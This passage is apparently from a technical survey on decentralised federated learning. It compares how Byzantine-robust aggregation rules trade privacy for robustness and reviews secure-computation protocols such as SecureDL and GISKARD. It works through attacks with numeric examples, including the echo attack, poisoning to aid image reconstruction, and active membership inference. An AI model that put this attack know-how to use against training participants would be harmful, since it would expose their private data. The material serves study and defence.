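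Some other protections still let neighbours compare the copies they receive. *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* describes DECOR, in which each client adds a single combined noise term to its gradient per round, so all its neighbours should receive the same model. Secure aggregation also allows this check if a client sends the same masked message to all its neighbours, as in the scheme with six clients arranged as a prism. Comparing the masked messages shows whether the sender was consistent without revealing its model, but it doesn't show whether the model is poisoned. The check fails in CESAR because each recipient gets a differently masked copy.

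With Zip-DL, even attempting the check weakens privacy, because neighbours have to pool their copies to do it.

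## Do the defences against poisoning leak private data?

Some defences do leak private data in decentralised learning. A client that distrusts its neighbours' models averages less, so the model it sends next fits its own data more closely. Pasquini and colleagues measured this for self-centred clipping, apparently the only robust rule for decentralised learning that anyone has tested for leakage. In experiments with a central server, robust rules sometimes leaked more than plain averaging and sometimes less.

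### How much of its own model a client keeps

Self-centred clipping shortens the difference between a neighbour's model and the client's own to a threshold whenever it exceeds that threshold. The line A–B–C, where the clients hold 12, 6 and 0, shows the effect of shrinking the threshold. The step size is again 0.5 and each link has a weight of 1/3.

| Clipping threshold | Model A settles at | Update A sends every round |
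|---|---|---|
| 4.5 or more (same as plain averaging) | 9 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 |

At a threshold of zero, each client trains alone, and A's message is its datum. The consensus distance is 72, compared with 18 under plain averaging. A gains nothing from the other clients, so it would do better to stop sending models.

Other rules change the client's own share by different amounts. Suppose all weights are equal and each rule expects one Byzantine neighbour.

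| Rule | Client's own share with 4 neighbours | With 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20% | 9% |
| IOS, one model discarded | 25% | 10% |
| CS₊ | 20–40% | 9–18% |
| Trimmed mean | 0 or 33%, depending on the parameter | 0 or 11% |
| BALANCE, default setting | 50% | 50% |
| Clipping that halves every difference | 60% | 55% |
| Clipping to a tenth of every difference | 92% | 91% |

Pasquini and colleagues argue that robust rules in general trade privacy for robustness because they magnify a client's own information. This argument fits BALANCE and clipping with a tight threshold, but it fits IOS and CS₊ much less well, and trimmed mean treats the client's own values the same as its neighbours' values.

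A larger share also makes old training steps last longer. If we ignore what comes back through the neighbours, a step from three rounds ago keeps 0.8% of its strength when the client's share is 20%, 22% when it is 60%, and 78% when it is 92%. A neighbour testing for membership therefore sees the combined effect of many rounds of training on the same records.

Tight clipping also makes it easier to recover gradients, because a neighbour no longer has to know every model the victim averaged. The victim's starting model can't be far from the update it sent in the previous round, which the neighbour already has:

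$$\lVert x_i^{t+1}-x_i^{t+1/2}\rVert\le(1-W_{ii})\,\tau$$

On a torus, the right-hand side is $0.8\tau$. If the threshold $\tau$ is as long as one training step, the error can be 80% of the gradient's length, which makes the recovered gradient nearly useless. With a threshold a tenth as long, the error is at most 8%, and the neighbour needs no other links.

### The echo attack

An attacker can produce the same overfitting on purpose. In Pasquini and colleagues' echo attack, the attacker uses functional marginalisation to isolate what a victim's own data contributed to the victim's update, then sends the result to all its neighbours, including the victim. The attacker needs no training data and trains no model.

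Suppose the attacker has four neighbours on a torus. The victim's latest training step moved its model from 10 to 10.5, and the other three neighbours sent 10, 10.1 and 9.9. The attacker has no model of its own to include, so it multiplies the victim's difference from the others by four and sends 10 + 4 × 0.5 = 12. If the victim's three other neighbours hold 10, the victim computes

$$\frac{10.5+12+10+10+10}{5}=10.5$$

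If the attacker had honestly sent 10, the victim would have ended up at 10.1. The echo cancels the averaging, so the victim keeps its whole step instead of a fifth of it. The attacker's other neighbours also average in the 12, which moves them to about 10.4, and they pass part of that shift back to the victim in later rounds. Pasquini and colleagues call this an echo chamber.

An attacker whose only neighbour is the victim has nothing to subtract and returns the update unchanged. In the example, the victim would then keep 0.2 of its 0.5. In the experiments, this simpler version did slightly worse than the full attack.

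The paper's appendix reports that, on a 36-client torus training ResNet20 on CIFAR-100, the victim's generalisation error was on average about ten times that of the clients who weren't targeted. The gap was widest early in training. The main text describes the same curves as showing a fourfold rise but gives no baseline, so the rise was large but its exact size is unclear.

Against a passive attacker, the leak falls to the level seen in federated learning once all the models agree. After an echo attack, the victim's risk stayed high even at consensus, because the attacker had pulled the shared model towards the victim's data.

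Pasquini and colleagues gave the attacker three neighbours, varied the victim's number of neighbours on CIFAR-100, and found that the attack was strongest against victims with few neighbours. This agrees with the example, where the attacker also has three neighbours and a victim with three neighbours keeps its whole step, while one with twelve keeps 31%. On the social network of 32 people, who have different numbers of links, the results varied widely between runs.

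### Clipping during an echo attack

Clipping should help by limiting how far the attacker's value of 12 can move the victim, but it also limits how far the honest neighbours can pull the victim back. With a threshold of 0.3, the example gives these results after one round.

| | Part of its 0.5 step the victim keeps, no attack | Under the echo attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.10 | 0.50 |
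| Clipping at 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

In this single round, clipping weakens the echo but makes the victim keep 2.6 times as much of its step when nobody attacks.

Over a full training run, clipping seems to have done more harm than good. Pasquini and colleagues ran the echo attack with and without clipping on a 36-client torus with CIFAR-10, and found that clipping tended to amplify the leak. They explain that clipping acts much like an echo, since both magnify the client's own parameters. As the threshold approaches zero, the attacker's extra advantage disappears because neighbours no longer influence the victim's model, but by then the victim is already overfitting by itself. The results, shown as curves, cover one communication graph and one dataset, so they establish that clipping can amplify the leak but not how often it does.

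### Reconstructing images through a server's robust rule

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, studied the same problem in federated learning. Their attacker is a single client that wants to reconstruct other clients' images and poisons training to make that easier. The server is honest, and the attacker sees only the global model. It proceeds as follows:

1. It subtracts two successive global models to get the combined gradient.
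2. It searches for images that would produce this gradient, using a neural network trained in advance to generate plausible images.
3. Because it doesn't know the server's aggregation rule, it tries imitations of several rules and keeps the one that fits best.
4. It sends the server an honest update, an update trained on backdoored data, or its gradient with the sign flipped.

Yue and colleagues expected robust rules to help the attacker in two ways. A rule that discards updates mixes fewer clients' data into the gradient, and Krum, for instance, keeps only one client's update. Robust rules can also slow training, and gradients from less-trained models tend to leak more.

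The test used ten clients that held very different mixes of labels from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Besides Krum and the median, the server's defences included DnC and FreqFed. DnC discards the updates that stand out most along the direction of greatest variation. FreqFed transforms the updates into frequencies, groups them by their low-frequency parts and keeps the largest group.

| What the attacker sent | Reconstruction under robust rules, compared with plain averaging | MNIST accuracy, plain averaging | MNIST accuracy, four robust rules |
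|---|---|---|---|
| Honest updates | Easier | 82.0% | 59.2–74.7% |
| Backdoored updates | Mostly easier | 69.4% | 57.7–72.5% |
| Sign-flipped updates | Harder where the rule stopped the attack, easier in other cases | 49.5% | 53.2–67.2% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the median defence suppressed the sign-flipping attack and made reconstruction harder. DnC restored much of the accuracy lost to sign-flipping, but in some cases the attacker's reconstructed images were closer to the originals than with no defence. A badly matched defence improved the attacker's reconstructions by 10–15%.

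Adding noise didn't reliably prevent the leakage. In the first 20 rounds, reconstructions tended to be better with more noise, even at an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2. Compared with no defence, Krum combined with noise helped both the backdoor and the sign-flipping attacker. However, adding noise to DnC or the median made reconstruction harder on Fashion-MNIST under sign-flipping.

These numbers may not measure leaked images. After ten rounds without defences, the reconstruction error on MNIST was between 0.25 and 0.29, depending on the attack and on how the model was initialised. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, always guessing the average MNIST image gives an error of about 0.26. An attacker whose image generator produces typical digits could therefore score about as well without learning anything about a particular client. That would also explain why strong noise appeared to help, since differential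 privacy at an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2 tightly limits what anyone can learn about one record. The theory doesn't settle the matter either, because it gives an upper limit on the reconstruction error, and the actual error need not fall when that limit does.

### Experiments in which robust rules leaked less

In *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that robust rules protected privacy somewhat, whereas Yue and colleagues mostly found that they harmed it. One of ten clients tried to identify which records the other nine had trained on. It was right 70% of the time under plain averaging and 63–67% of the time under six existing robust rules. Their own rule, InferGuard, rejects updates too far from the median and lowered this to 61%. The test used only 300 records, so the smallest of these differences could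 be due to chance.

The results for image reconstruction were mixed. The attacker trained a generator to imitate a class of images it didn't have, and Xu and colleagues scored how similar the generated images were to real ones, with 1 meaning identical. On MNIST, the score was 0.53 under plain averaging, which has no defence, 0.66 under Multi-Krum and 0.22 under InferGuard. Multi-Krum had let the malicious update through in almost every round. When the attacker adapted to InferGuard by keeping its changes small, the score rose to 0.48, only slightly below the score with no defence.

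*Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger comparison on four datasets. When the attacker only observed, membership inference was less accurate under the median and trimmed mean than under plain averaging in 15 of 16 comparisons, by at most six percentage points. DeepSight, a filter designed against backdoors, raised the attack's accuracy from 64% to 73% on hospital records.

In their own active attack, the attacker takes a record it wants to test, gives it a wrong label, and mixes the resulting gradient with ordinary ones until its direction differs from the honest updates no more than they differ from each other. The global model goes back to classifying the record correctly only if an honest client holds it with its correct label, because that client's training corrects the error. Robust rules gave uneven protection. The median reduced the attack's accuracy from 91%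 to 75% on CIFAR-10, where clients had similar data, but raised it from 90% to 91% on the hospital records.

The rule proposed by Mo and colleagues, which discards the updates that point furthest from the rest, did better in both cases, with 71% and 80%. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that robust rules in general check for updates that corrupt the model, so an attacker can stay within their limits and still use its updates to extract information.

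### Which results apply on a graph

With a server, a median or trimmed mean limits how far any one client can move the global model, so a small drop in leakage to an observing client is plausible. On a graph, neighbours see the victim's own update directly, so the reassuring results from the server setting don't carry over to rules such as tight clipping. For the same reason, it matters less on a graph that Krum passes on one client's update.

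Robust rules also slow mixing. Touat and colleagues found a lasting leak after early overfitting. If this also occurs under robust rules, a tight clipping threshold does the most harm in the first rounds, when clients with different data disagree most and clipping removes most of what they could learn from each other.

Active probing also carries over to decentralised learning, where the graph makes it easier because the attacker can target one victim. The attacker can also use what it has inferred to decide how to poison. In a proof for a server that uses the robust rule SMEA, *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) constructs Byzantine clients that first test whether an honest client's data contain a particular record, then choose what to send based on the result.

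Better mixing could offset part of the loss. Touat and colleagues combined noise with a changing graph at $\varepsilon$ = 50 and got higher accuracy and less membership leakage than on a fixed graph with a limit twice as strict ($\varepsilon$ = 25). Their clients used plain averaging, so the experiment doesn't show whether a changing graph would also make up for clipping.

Among the robust rules, CS₊ looks like a better choice than a tight fixed threshold. When a client expects one Byzantine neighbour, CS₊ clips only the most distant model and leaves the rest unchanged, however far apart the models are. The paper that introduced CS₊ tests it against poisoning but not for leakage. A client that adopts it should therefore run a membership test on its own outgoing updates, using records it trained on and records it held back.

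## Can clients filter out poisoned models without reading any model?

Clients can filter out poisoned models by using multi-party computation to run a robust rule on models that none of them can read. The existing protocols work in small tests, but they use a lot of resources. One requires every client to take part in every calculation and has been timed with at most 30 clients. Another could in principle serve a million clients, but it would require so much communication that training even a small model would be impractical.

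### Computing with numbers that nobody can read

The basic tool is *secret sharing*, in which a client splits a number into random pieces and gives one piece to each participant. Suppose A, B and C again hold the updates 6, 3 and 0, and use arithmetic that wraps round at 1,000. Each client picks two pieces at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its update.

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Total after wrapping round |
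|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's update | 412 | 873 | 721 | 6 |
| B's update | 250 | 604 | 149 | 3 |
| C's update | 531 | 98 | 371 | 0 |
| Sum of the pieces each client holds | 193 | 575 | 241 | 9 |

Any two pieces of an update are random numbers that reveal nothing about it. If the clients announce only the last row, they learn that the updates add up to 9. Clients can also keep calculating with the pieces before they reveal anything, which they can't do with the masks in secure aggregation.

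Adding shared numbers needs no messages, because each client adds up its own pieces. Multiplying them needs an exchange of messages and a set of random numbers prepared in advance, called a *Beaver triple*. The triple consists of pieces of two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *c*. To multiply *x* and *y*, the clients reveal $x-a$ and $y-b$, which look random, and use

$$xy=c+(x-a)\,b+(y-b)\,a+(x-a)(y-b)$$

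With *x* = 6, *y* = 3, *a* = 10 and *b* = 20, the clients reveal *x* − *a* = −4 and *y* − *b* = −17. The formula gives 200 − 80 − 170 + 68 = 18. Each client can compute its own piece of the 18 without learning *x* or *y*.

Comparisons take much more work. Nobody can tell from the pieces in the first two rows which update is larger, because that depends on how often the totals wrap round. Clients have to work this out from the binary digits of the hidden numbers, which takes many multiplications.

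Sorting needs many comparisons, and clients can't use earlier results to skip any, because their choice of what to compare next would reveal the order. Sorting five hidden values in a fixed sequence takes nine comparisons. To compute the trimmed mean of five models with 124,000 parameters each, a client would have to do this for each parameter, which takes about 1.1 million secure comparisons per round.

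### The early version with two servers

Distance-based rules need far fewer comparisons, and the first protocol for them relied on two servers. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020), each client splits its update into two pieces and sends one to each server. The servers jointly compute the distance between each pair of updates. One server learns these distances and uses a rule such as Krum to decide which updates to keep. The other learns only the final average, which is exactly what the rule would produce from readable updates. Uploading took clients less than twice as long as without protection.

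The servers must not collude with each other, and the distances leak information. If the server that sees the distances also controlled a client, it could have that client submit a guess at a victim's update and see how close the guess was. *PRoVeFL* (2026) uses several servers and keeps updates private as long as at least one server is honest. Clients in decentralised learning have no servers, so they have to run the computation themselves.

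### SecureDL: a filter that all clients compute together

Ghavamipour, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness*, designed SecureDL for this purpose. Every client sends a piece of its update to every other client. For each recipient, the clients then jointly do the following, without revealing any intermediate result:

1. They compute the cosine similarity between the recipient's update and each of the others. It is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
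2. They replace every update whose similarity is below a threshold with zeros.
3. They rescale the remaining updates to the length of the recipient's own update.
4. They average these with the recipient's update and reveal the result to the recipient.

Suppose the recipient's update is (3, 4) and the others are (4, 3), (400, 300) and (−3, −4). Their cosine similarities to the recipient's update are 0.96, 0.96 and −1, so the filter removes (−3, −4) and shrinks (400, 300) to (4, 3). The filter needs one comparison per update instead of several per parameter. Rescaling also requires division and square roots, which the clients approximate with about 15 rounds of additions and multiplications.

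In the main experiments, ten clients held random shares of the same data. Two of them were Byzantine in most of the tests, and four were Byzantine in the test that mixed several attacks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | No attack | Reversed updates | Enlarged updates | Random noise | Wrong labels | Mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84.2% | 53.8% | 13.4% | 16.3% | 60.3% | 10.2% |
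| Trimmed mean on readable updates | 83.3% | 81.9% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |
| SecureDL | 82.3% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 81.6% | 75.1% | 80.1% |

SecureDL's accuracy was within a percentage point of trimmed mean's in all but one of the tests on street-view house numbers and Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, it was about as accurate as the best unprotected rule even when 80% of the clients were Byzantine. Like BALANCE, it can withstand attacks from a majority of clients because each client compares the updates it receives with its own.

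These attacks are crude, though, and none targets the cosine filter. With a threshold close to zero, attackers could send updates almost perpendicular to the honest direction, and the filter would accept them at full length. If eight of ten clients did this, the average would move four times as far in the attackers' direction as in the honest one.

Ghavamipour and colleagues state that SecureDL tolerates up to *n* − 1 dishonest clients out of *n*, but their privacy proof covers that many colluding clients only if those clients follow the protocol. A Byzantine client could wait until the filter has run and add 100 to its piece of the result, which would shift the result by 100. They point out that authentication codes on the pieces would prevent this. Their timings don't include preparing these codes or the Beaver triples.

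| Time per aggregation | 3 clients | 10 clients | 30 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network for CIFAR-10 | 0.3 s | 2.2 s | 15.9 s |
| Small network for MNIST | 0.2 s | 1.5 s | 11.6 s |

The measurements come from machines on a local network, and the amount of data sent would matter more over slower links. The total grows with the number of parameters and with the cube of the number of clients, so 30 clients send about 27 times as much as ten. SecureDL also needs a complete graph, since every client exchanges pieces with every other.

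Clients can reduce the total work by choosing a small random committee to compute for everyone. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) describes such a protocol, which also withstands participants who break the rules. But the committee has to receive and check pieces from all clients, so each member's workload grows with the number of clients.

### GISKARD: finding a median by counting

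Touat and colleagues designed GISKARD to avoid both the secure comparisons and the overloaded committee. It finds the median of each parameter by repeatedly asking all clients whether their value is at or below a public number, the *pivot*. Because the pivot is public, each client can make this comparison without cryptography. The client then secretly shares only its answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the protocol reveals how many clients answered yes.

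The client from the earlier examples holds 1.0, its honest neighbours hold 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and the attacker holds 100. They search for the median between −2 and 2 and stop when the remaining interval is 0.25 wide. A count of at least three out of five means the median is at or below the pivot. The attacker always answers 0.

| Step | Pivot | Honest clients at or below it | Count | Remaining interval |
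|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 4 | 4 | 1 to 1.25 |

The result is the middle of the last interval, 1.125, and the true median is 1.1. If the attacker always answered 1 instead, the count in step 2 would be three, the search would continue in the other half of the interval, and the result would be 0.875.

An attacker can't do much more damage than this, because it can't submit an answer of 100. The clients who add up the answers first check that each hidden answer *b* satisfies $b(1-b)=0$, which is true only of 0 and 1, and they replace any other answer with 0. Each Byzantine client therefore changes a count by at most one. Touat and colleagues prove that, before any privacy noise, the result $\hat M$ satisfies

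$$|\hat M-\bar x_H|\le\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{\lceil n/2\rceil-f}}\;\sigma_H+\frac q2$$

where $\bar x_H$ and $\sigma_H$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, *f* is the number of Byzantine clients and *q* is the width at which the search stops. In the example, the limit is 0.28, and the worse of the two results is 0.175 from the honest mean of 1.05.

Other robust rules fit this method less well. Krum needs the distances between all pairs of updates, and CAF, the filter in CafCor, needs too many resource-intensive operations on hidden numbers.

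### Committees arranged in a tree

Small committees do the counting. They use a different kind of secret sharing, called *Shamir's scheme*, because the pieces in the first example are useless if a single participant withholds one. A client that wants to share 6 picks a random line that passes through 6 at position 0, such as $6+4x$. It gives the committee members the heights at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 10, 14, 18 and 22. Any two members can reconstruct the line and find the 6, while one member alone learns nothing. If one member falsely reports 30 instead of 18, the other three points still fall on one line, which shows that the 30 is wrong.

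With a higher-degree curve, more members must cooperate to read a secret. This form of secret sharing works even when some pieces are missing or false, but it protects against fewer colluders than SecureDL's method, which stays private as long as one participant is honest. GISKARD requires that fewer than a quarter of each committee's members be corrupt.

Each step of the search runs as follows:

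1. Every client shares its answers with the *base committee* assigned to it.
2. The base committee checks that the answers are valid and adds them up.
3. It passes its hidden subtotal to a parent committee, which adds the subtotals it receives and passes on the result in turn.
4. The root committee adds random noise to the hidden total, reveals the noisy total and sends the next pivot back down the tree.

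Before training, the clients agree on a random seed that assigns them to committees. Touat and colleagues prove that committees of size $O(\log n)$ are enough if fewer than a quarter of all clients are Byzantine, but the constant is large. They require the chance that any committee has too many Byzantine members to be below one in a trillion. A standard tail bound then gives about 300 members per committee if 10% of clients are Byzantine, and about 3,800 if 20% are.

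### What a million clients would have to send

The amount of data each client handles depends heavily on committee size. For a million clients, 1% of them Byzantine, the researchers report that GISKARD's busiest client handles 722 times less data than a member of a single committee serving everyone. The reduction is about 310-fold with 5% Byzantine and about 14-fold with 20%, so it approaches three orders of magnitude only when attackers are rare.

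With 10% of clients Byzantine, the busiest client still sends and receives 1.99 terabytes to find the median of one parameter in ten steps, which takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so one round of training the softmax regression with 7,850 parameters would keep that client busy for about four years. Using different root committees for different parameters would spread the load, but GISKARD reuses one tree.

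Touat and colleagues measured the resources used by each building block in their own code and calculated the totals, without running the protocol with a million clients. They calculated that the resources needed per client grow only about fivefold as the network grows from a thousand clients to a million. This slow growth doesn't make GISKARD practical for neural networks.

### What the revealed results leak

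SecureDL hides every model, but the averages clients receive can still leak information about individual updates. The filter depends on the recipient's own update, so recipients get different averages, and two colluders can subtract one from the other, as under ordinary secure aggregation. Suppose P and Q collude, and the filter accepts V, X and Y for P but only X and Y for Q. P and Q each divide their average by the length of their own update to undo the rescaling, and the difference is the direction of V's update. The privacy proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only what clients learn beyond the averages they receive.

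GISKARD gives every client the same median, so clients have no differing results to compare. Without noise, however, the counts would reveal information about the clients' values. In the example, the counts of 0, 2, 4 and 4 show that two values lie between 0 and 1, two lie between 1 and 1.25, and one is above 1.5. Clients who knew four of the values could work out which range the fifth is in. Any client could also test whether a particular record was used to train the final model, as in federated learning. Touat and colleagues criticise SecureDL and the 2023 committee protocol for revealing their results without noise.

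GISKARD's noise gives client-level differential privacy. Each committee member contributes a part of the noise, so no single client knows the total. The clients compare their values before the noise comes in, so it doesn't push honest models apart. The noise on each count has variance

$$\frac{T\,d\,N}{2\rho},\qquad \varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$$

for *T* rounds, *d* parameters and *N* search steps, ignoring small corrections.

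The noise that protects privacy doesn't depend on the number of clients, so it matters more in smaller networks. With 100 rounds, 7,850 parameters, ten steps, $\varepsilon$ = 10 and $\delta$ = 0.00001, each count is typically off by about 1,600 clients. That is 0.16% of a network of a million, but it makes the counts meaningless for 100 hospitals. The number of attackers that GISKARD provably tolerates also falls by the largest error in any count, which is about 10,000 here.

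Touat and colleagues compared GISKARD's noise with local noise on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Their simulation left out the cryptography and had 11,850 clients, 24% of them Byzantine. GISKARD was the most accurate method in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level. Against one of the strongest attacks, it reached 63% accuracy at $\varepsilon$ = 100, while the CAF filter with local noise reached 16%. The comparison supports adding noise after aggregation, but only at values of $\varepsilon$ between 10 and 100, which give very weak protection.

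### What the median loses when clients' data differ

Taking the median of clients' parameters discards minority values, including those from honest clients. If three clients propose 0 for a parameter and two propose 10, the average is 4 and the median is 0. If the two clients proposing 10 are the only hospitals with cases of a rare disease, the shared model may never learn to recognise it.

An experiment with 100 clients, 25 of them Byzantine, shows how much this matters. It used no noise or cryptography. The attackers knew every honest update and used either ALIE or Fall of Empires, an attack aimed at the median and the trimmed mean. The table shows the lower of the accuracies under the two attacks. In the most uneven MNIST setting, about half the clients had at least three quarters of their images from one class.

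| Dataset | Clients' data | GISKARD's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | similar | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| | moderately different | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| | very different | 18% | 47% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | similar | 77% | 78% | 82% |
| | moderately different | 71% | 71% | 78% |
| | very different | 15% | 33% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 48% | 43% | 70% |
| | moderately different | 21% | 26% | 59% |
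| | very different | 11% | 10% | 29% |

On CIFAR-10, the median lost more than half its accuracy when clients' data differed moderately, and it was barely better than guessing when their data differed most. CAF did much better throughout, but it takes too many resources to run on hidden updates. Clients with very different data therefore have to choose between CAF's stronger protection and the median's ability to keep updates hidden.

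### Testing GISKARD's assumptions

GISKARD needs a *synchronous* network, in which every message from an honest client arrives within a known time. If a client's answer is missing, the committee counts it as 0, which means the client's value is above the pivot. A hospital that loses its connection therefore has the same effect as an attacker who pushes every parameter upwards. Phones often drop out, so synchrony is hardest to achieve in the large networks GISKARD is designed for.

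It also assumes that clients have authenticated identities. The limit of a quarter applies to identities, so adding 34 fake ones to 100 honest clients is enough to exceed it. As with CESAR, someone has to check who is joining.

The attacker must choose which clients to corrupt before the seed assigns them to committees. The tree stays the same throughout training, and all clients know the seed that determines its members. An attacker who could corrupt clients later would need only about 75 of the million clients to read every answer sent to one base committee of 300. In the example, the corrupted members would learn that the client with 1.2 has a value between 1 and 1.25, and that the client with 0.9 has one between 0 and 1. The answers reveal most about clients close to the median. Forming new committees in every round would make such an attack harder but would mean repeating the setup.

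GISKARD also replaces neighbour averaging with a single median across all clients, who then start the next round from the same model. Attackers therefore can't surround a victim or send different models to different neighbours. But clients can no longer communicate only with a few trusted partners, and they lose the communication savings of a sparse graph. The arrangement resembles federated learning with the committees in place of the server.

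### Choosing neighbours instead of hiding models

Clients can avoid the overhead of cryptography by choosing carefully who receives their models. In *A Secure and Private Distributed Bayesian Federated Learning Design*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that each device select new neighbours every round, choosing them so that a curious neighbour can't recover the device's training step.

The design is meant to counter the subtraction attack. In the earlier example, B started round two at 3. If A has no link to C, it can only average its own 6 and B's 3, so it estimates 4.5 and calculates B's datum as 8.5 instead of 10. Yang and colleagues require this error to stay above a minimum for every neighbour that receives a device's models in two consecutive rounds.

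Their devices use *Bayesian* training, which gives each parameter a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of a single value. The condition covers both:

$$\sum_k(\mu_k-\hat\mu_k)^2+(\sigma_k-\hat\sigma_k)^2\ge\psi$$

Here $\hat\mu_k$ and $\hat\sigma_k$ are the neighbour's estimates and $\psi$ is the limit.

To detect poisoned models, a device makes the same kind of estimate for its neighbours. Honest training shouldn't move a model far from its starting point, so the device gives little weight to a neighbour whose model is far from the estimate. Privacy and defence therefore conflict, because the estimate must be poor to protect privacy but accurate to detect poisoning. Each device chooses its links with a neural network, trained in advance on past runs, that tries to satisfy both conditions and still mix the models quickly.

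Yang and colleagues simulated 6 to 12 devices. With one attacker among six devices on MNIST, their neighbour selection method was as accurate as a system that encrypts models and attaches a cryptographic proof to each, and up to 30% more accurate than random links. As the number of attackers among 12 devices increased, the system with proofs became more accurate than neighbour selection. It improved on the undefended methods by up to 35%, compared with 25% for neighbour selection.

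Neighbour selection took about 30 milliseconds to compute, whereas generating a proof took 7 seconds and encrypting one megabyte would take about 11 seconds. After the same training time on CIFAR-10, neighbour selection was up to 20% more accurate than the system with proofs.

With ordinary training and random links, neighbours knew a device's starting model exactly in about 30% of cases. Neighbour selection made their estimates of that model less accurate, and gradient inversion then failed to produce recognisable images from three datasets.

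The attackers in these simulations sent random models, which are the easiest kind to detect. An attacker whose model stayed within the estimate's error would pass the test. The privacy condition also covers only one curious neighbour at a time, so two neighbours could combine their messages and improve the estimate. Every neighbour still receives a complete model on which it can test for membership.

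The method also depends on knowing who is linked to whom. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) points out that earlier work on changing graphs assumes that clients report their links honestly, although a Byzantine client can hide real neighbours or invent false ones. If A concealed a link to C, B would expect A's estimate to be 4.5 and consider itself safe, but A would compute the correct starting model of 3 and recover B's datum.
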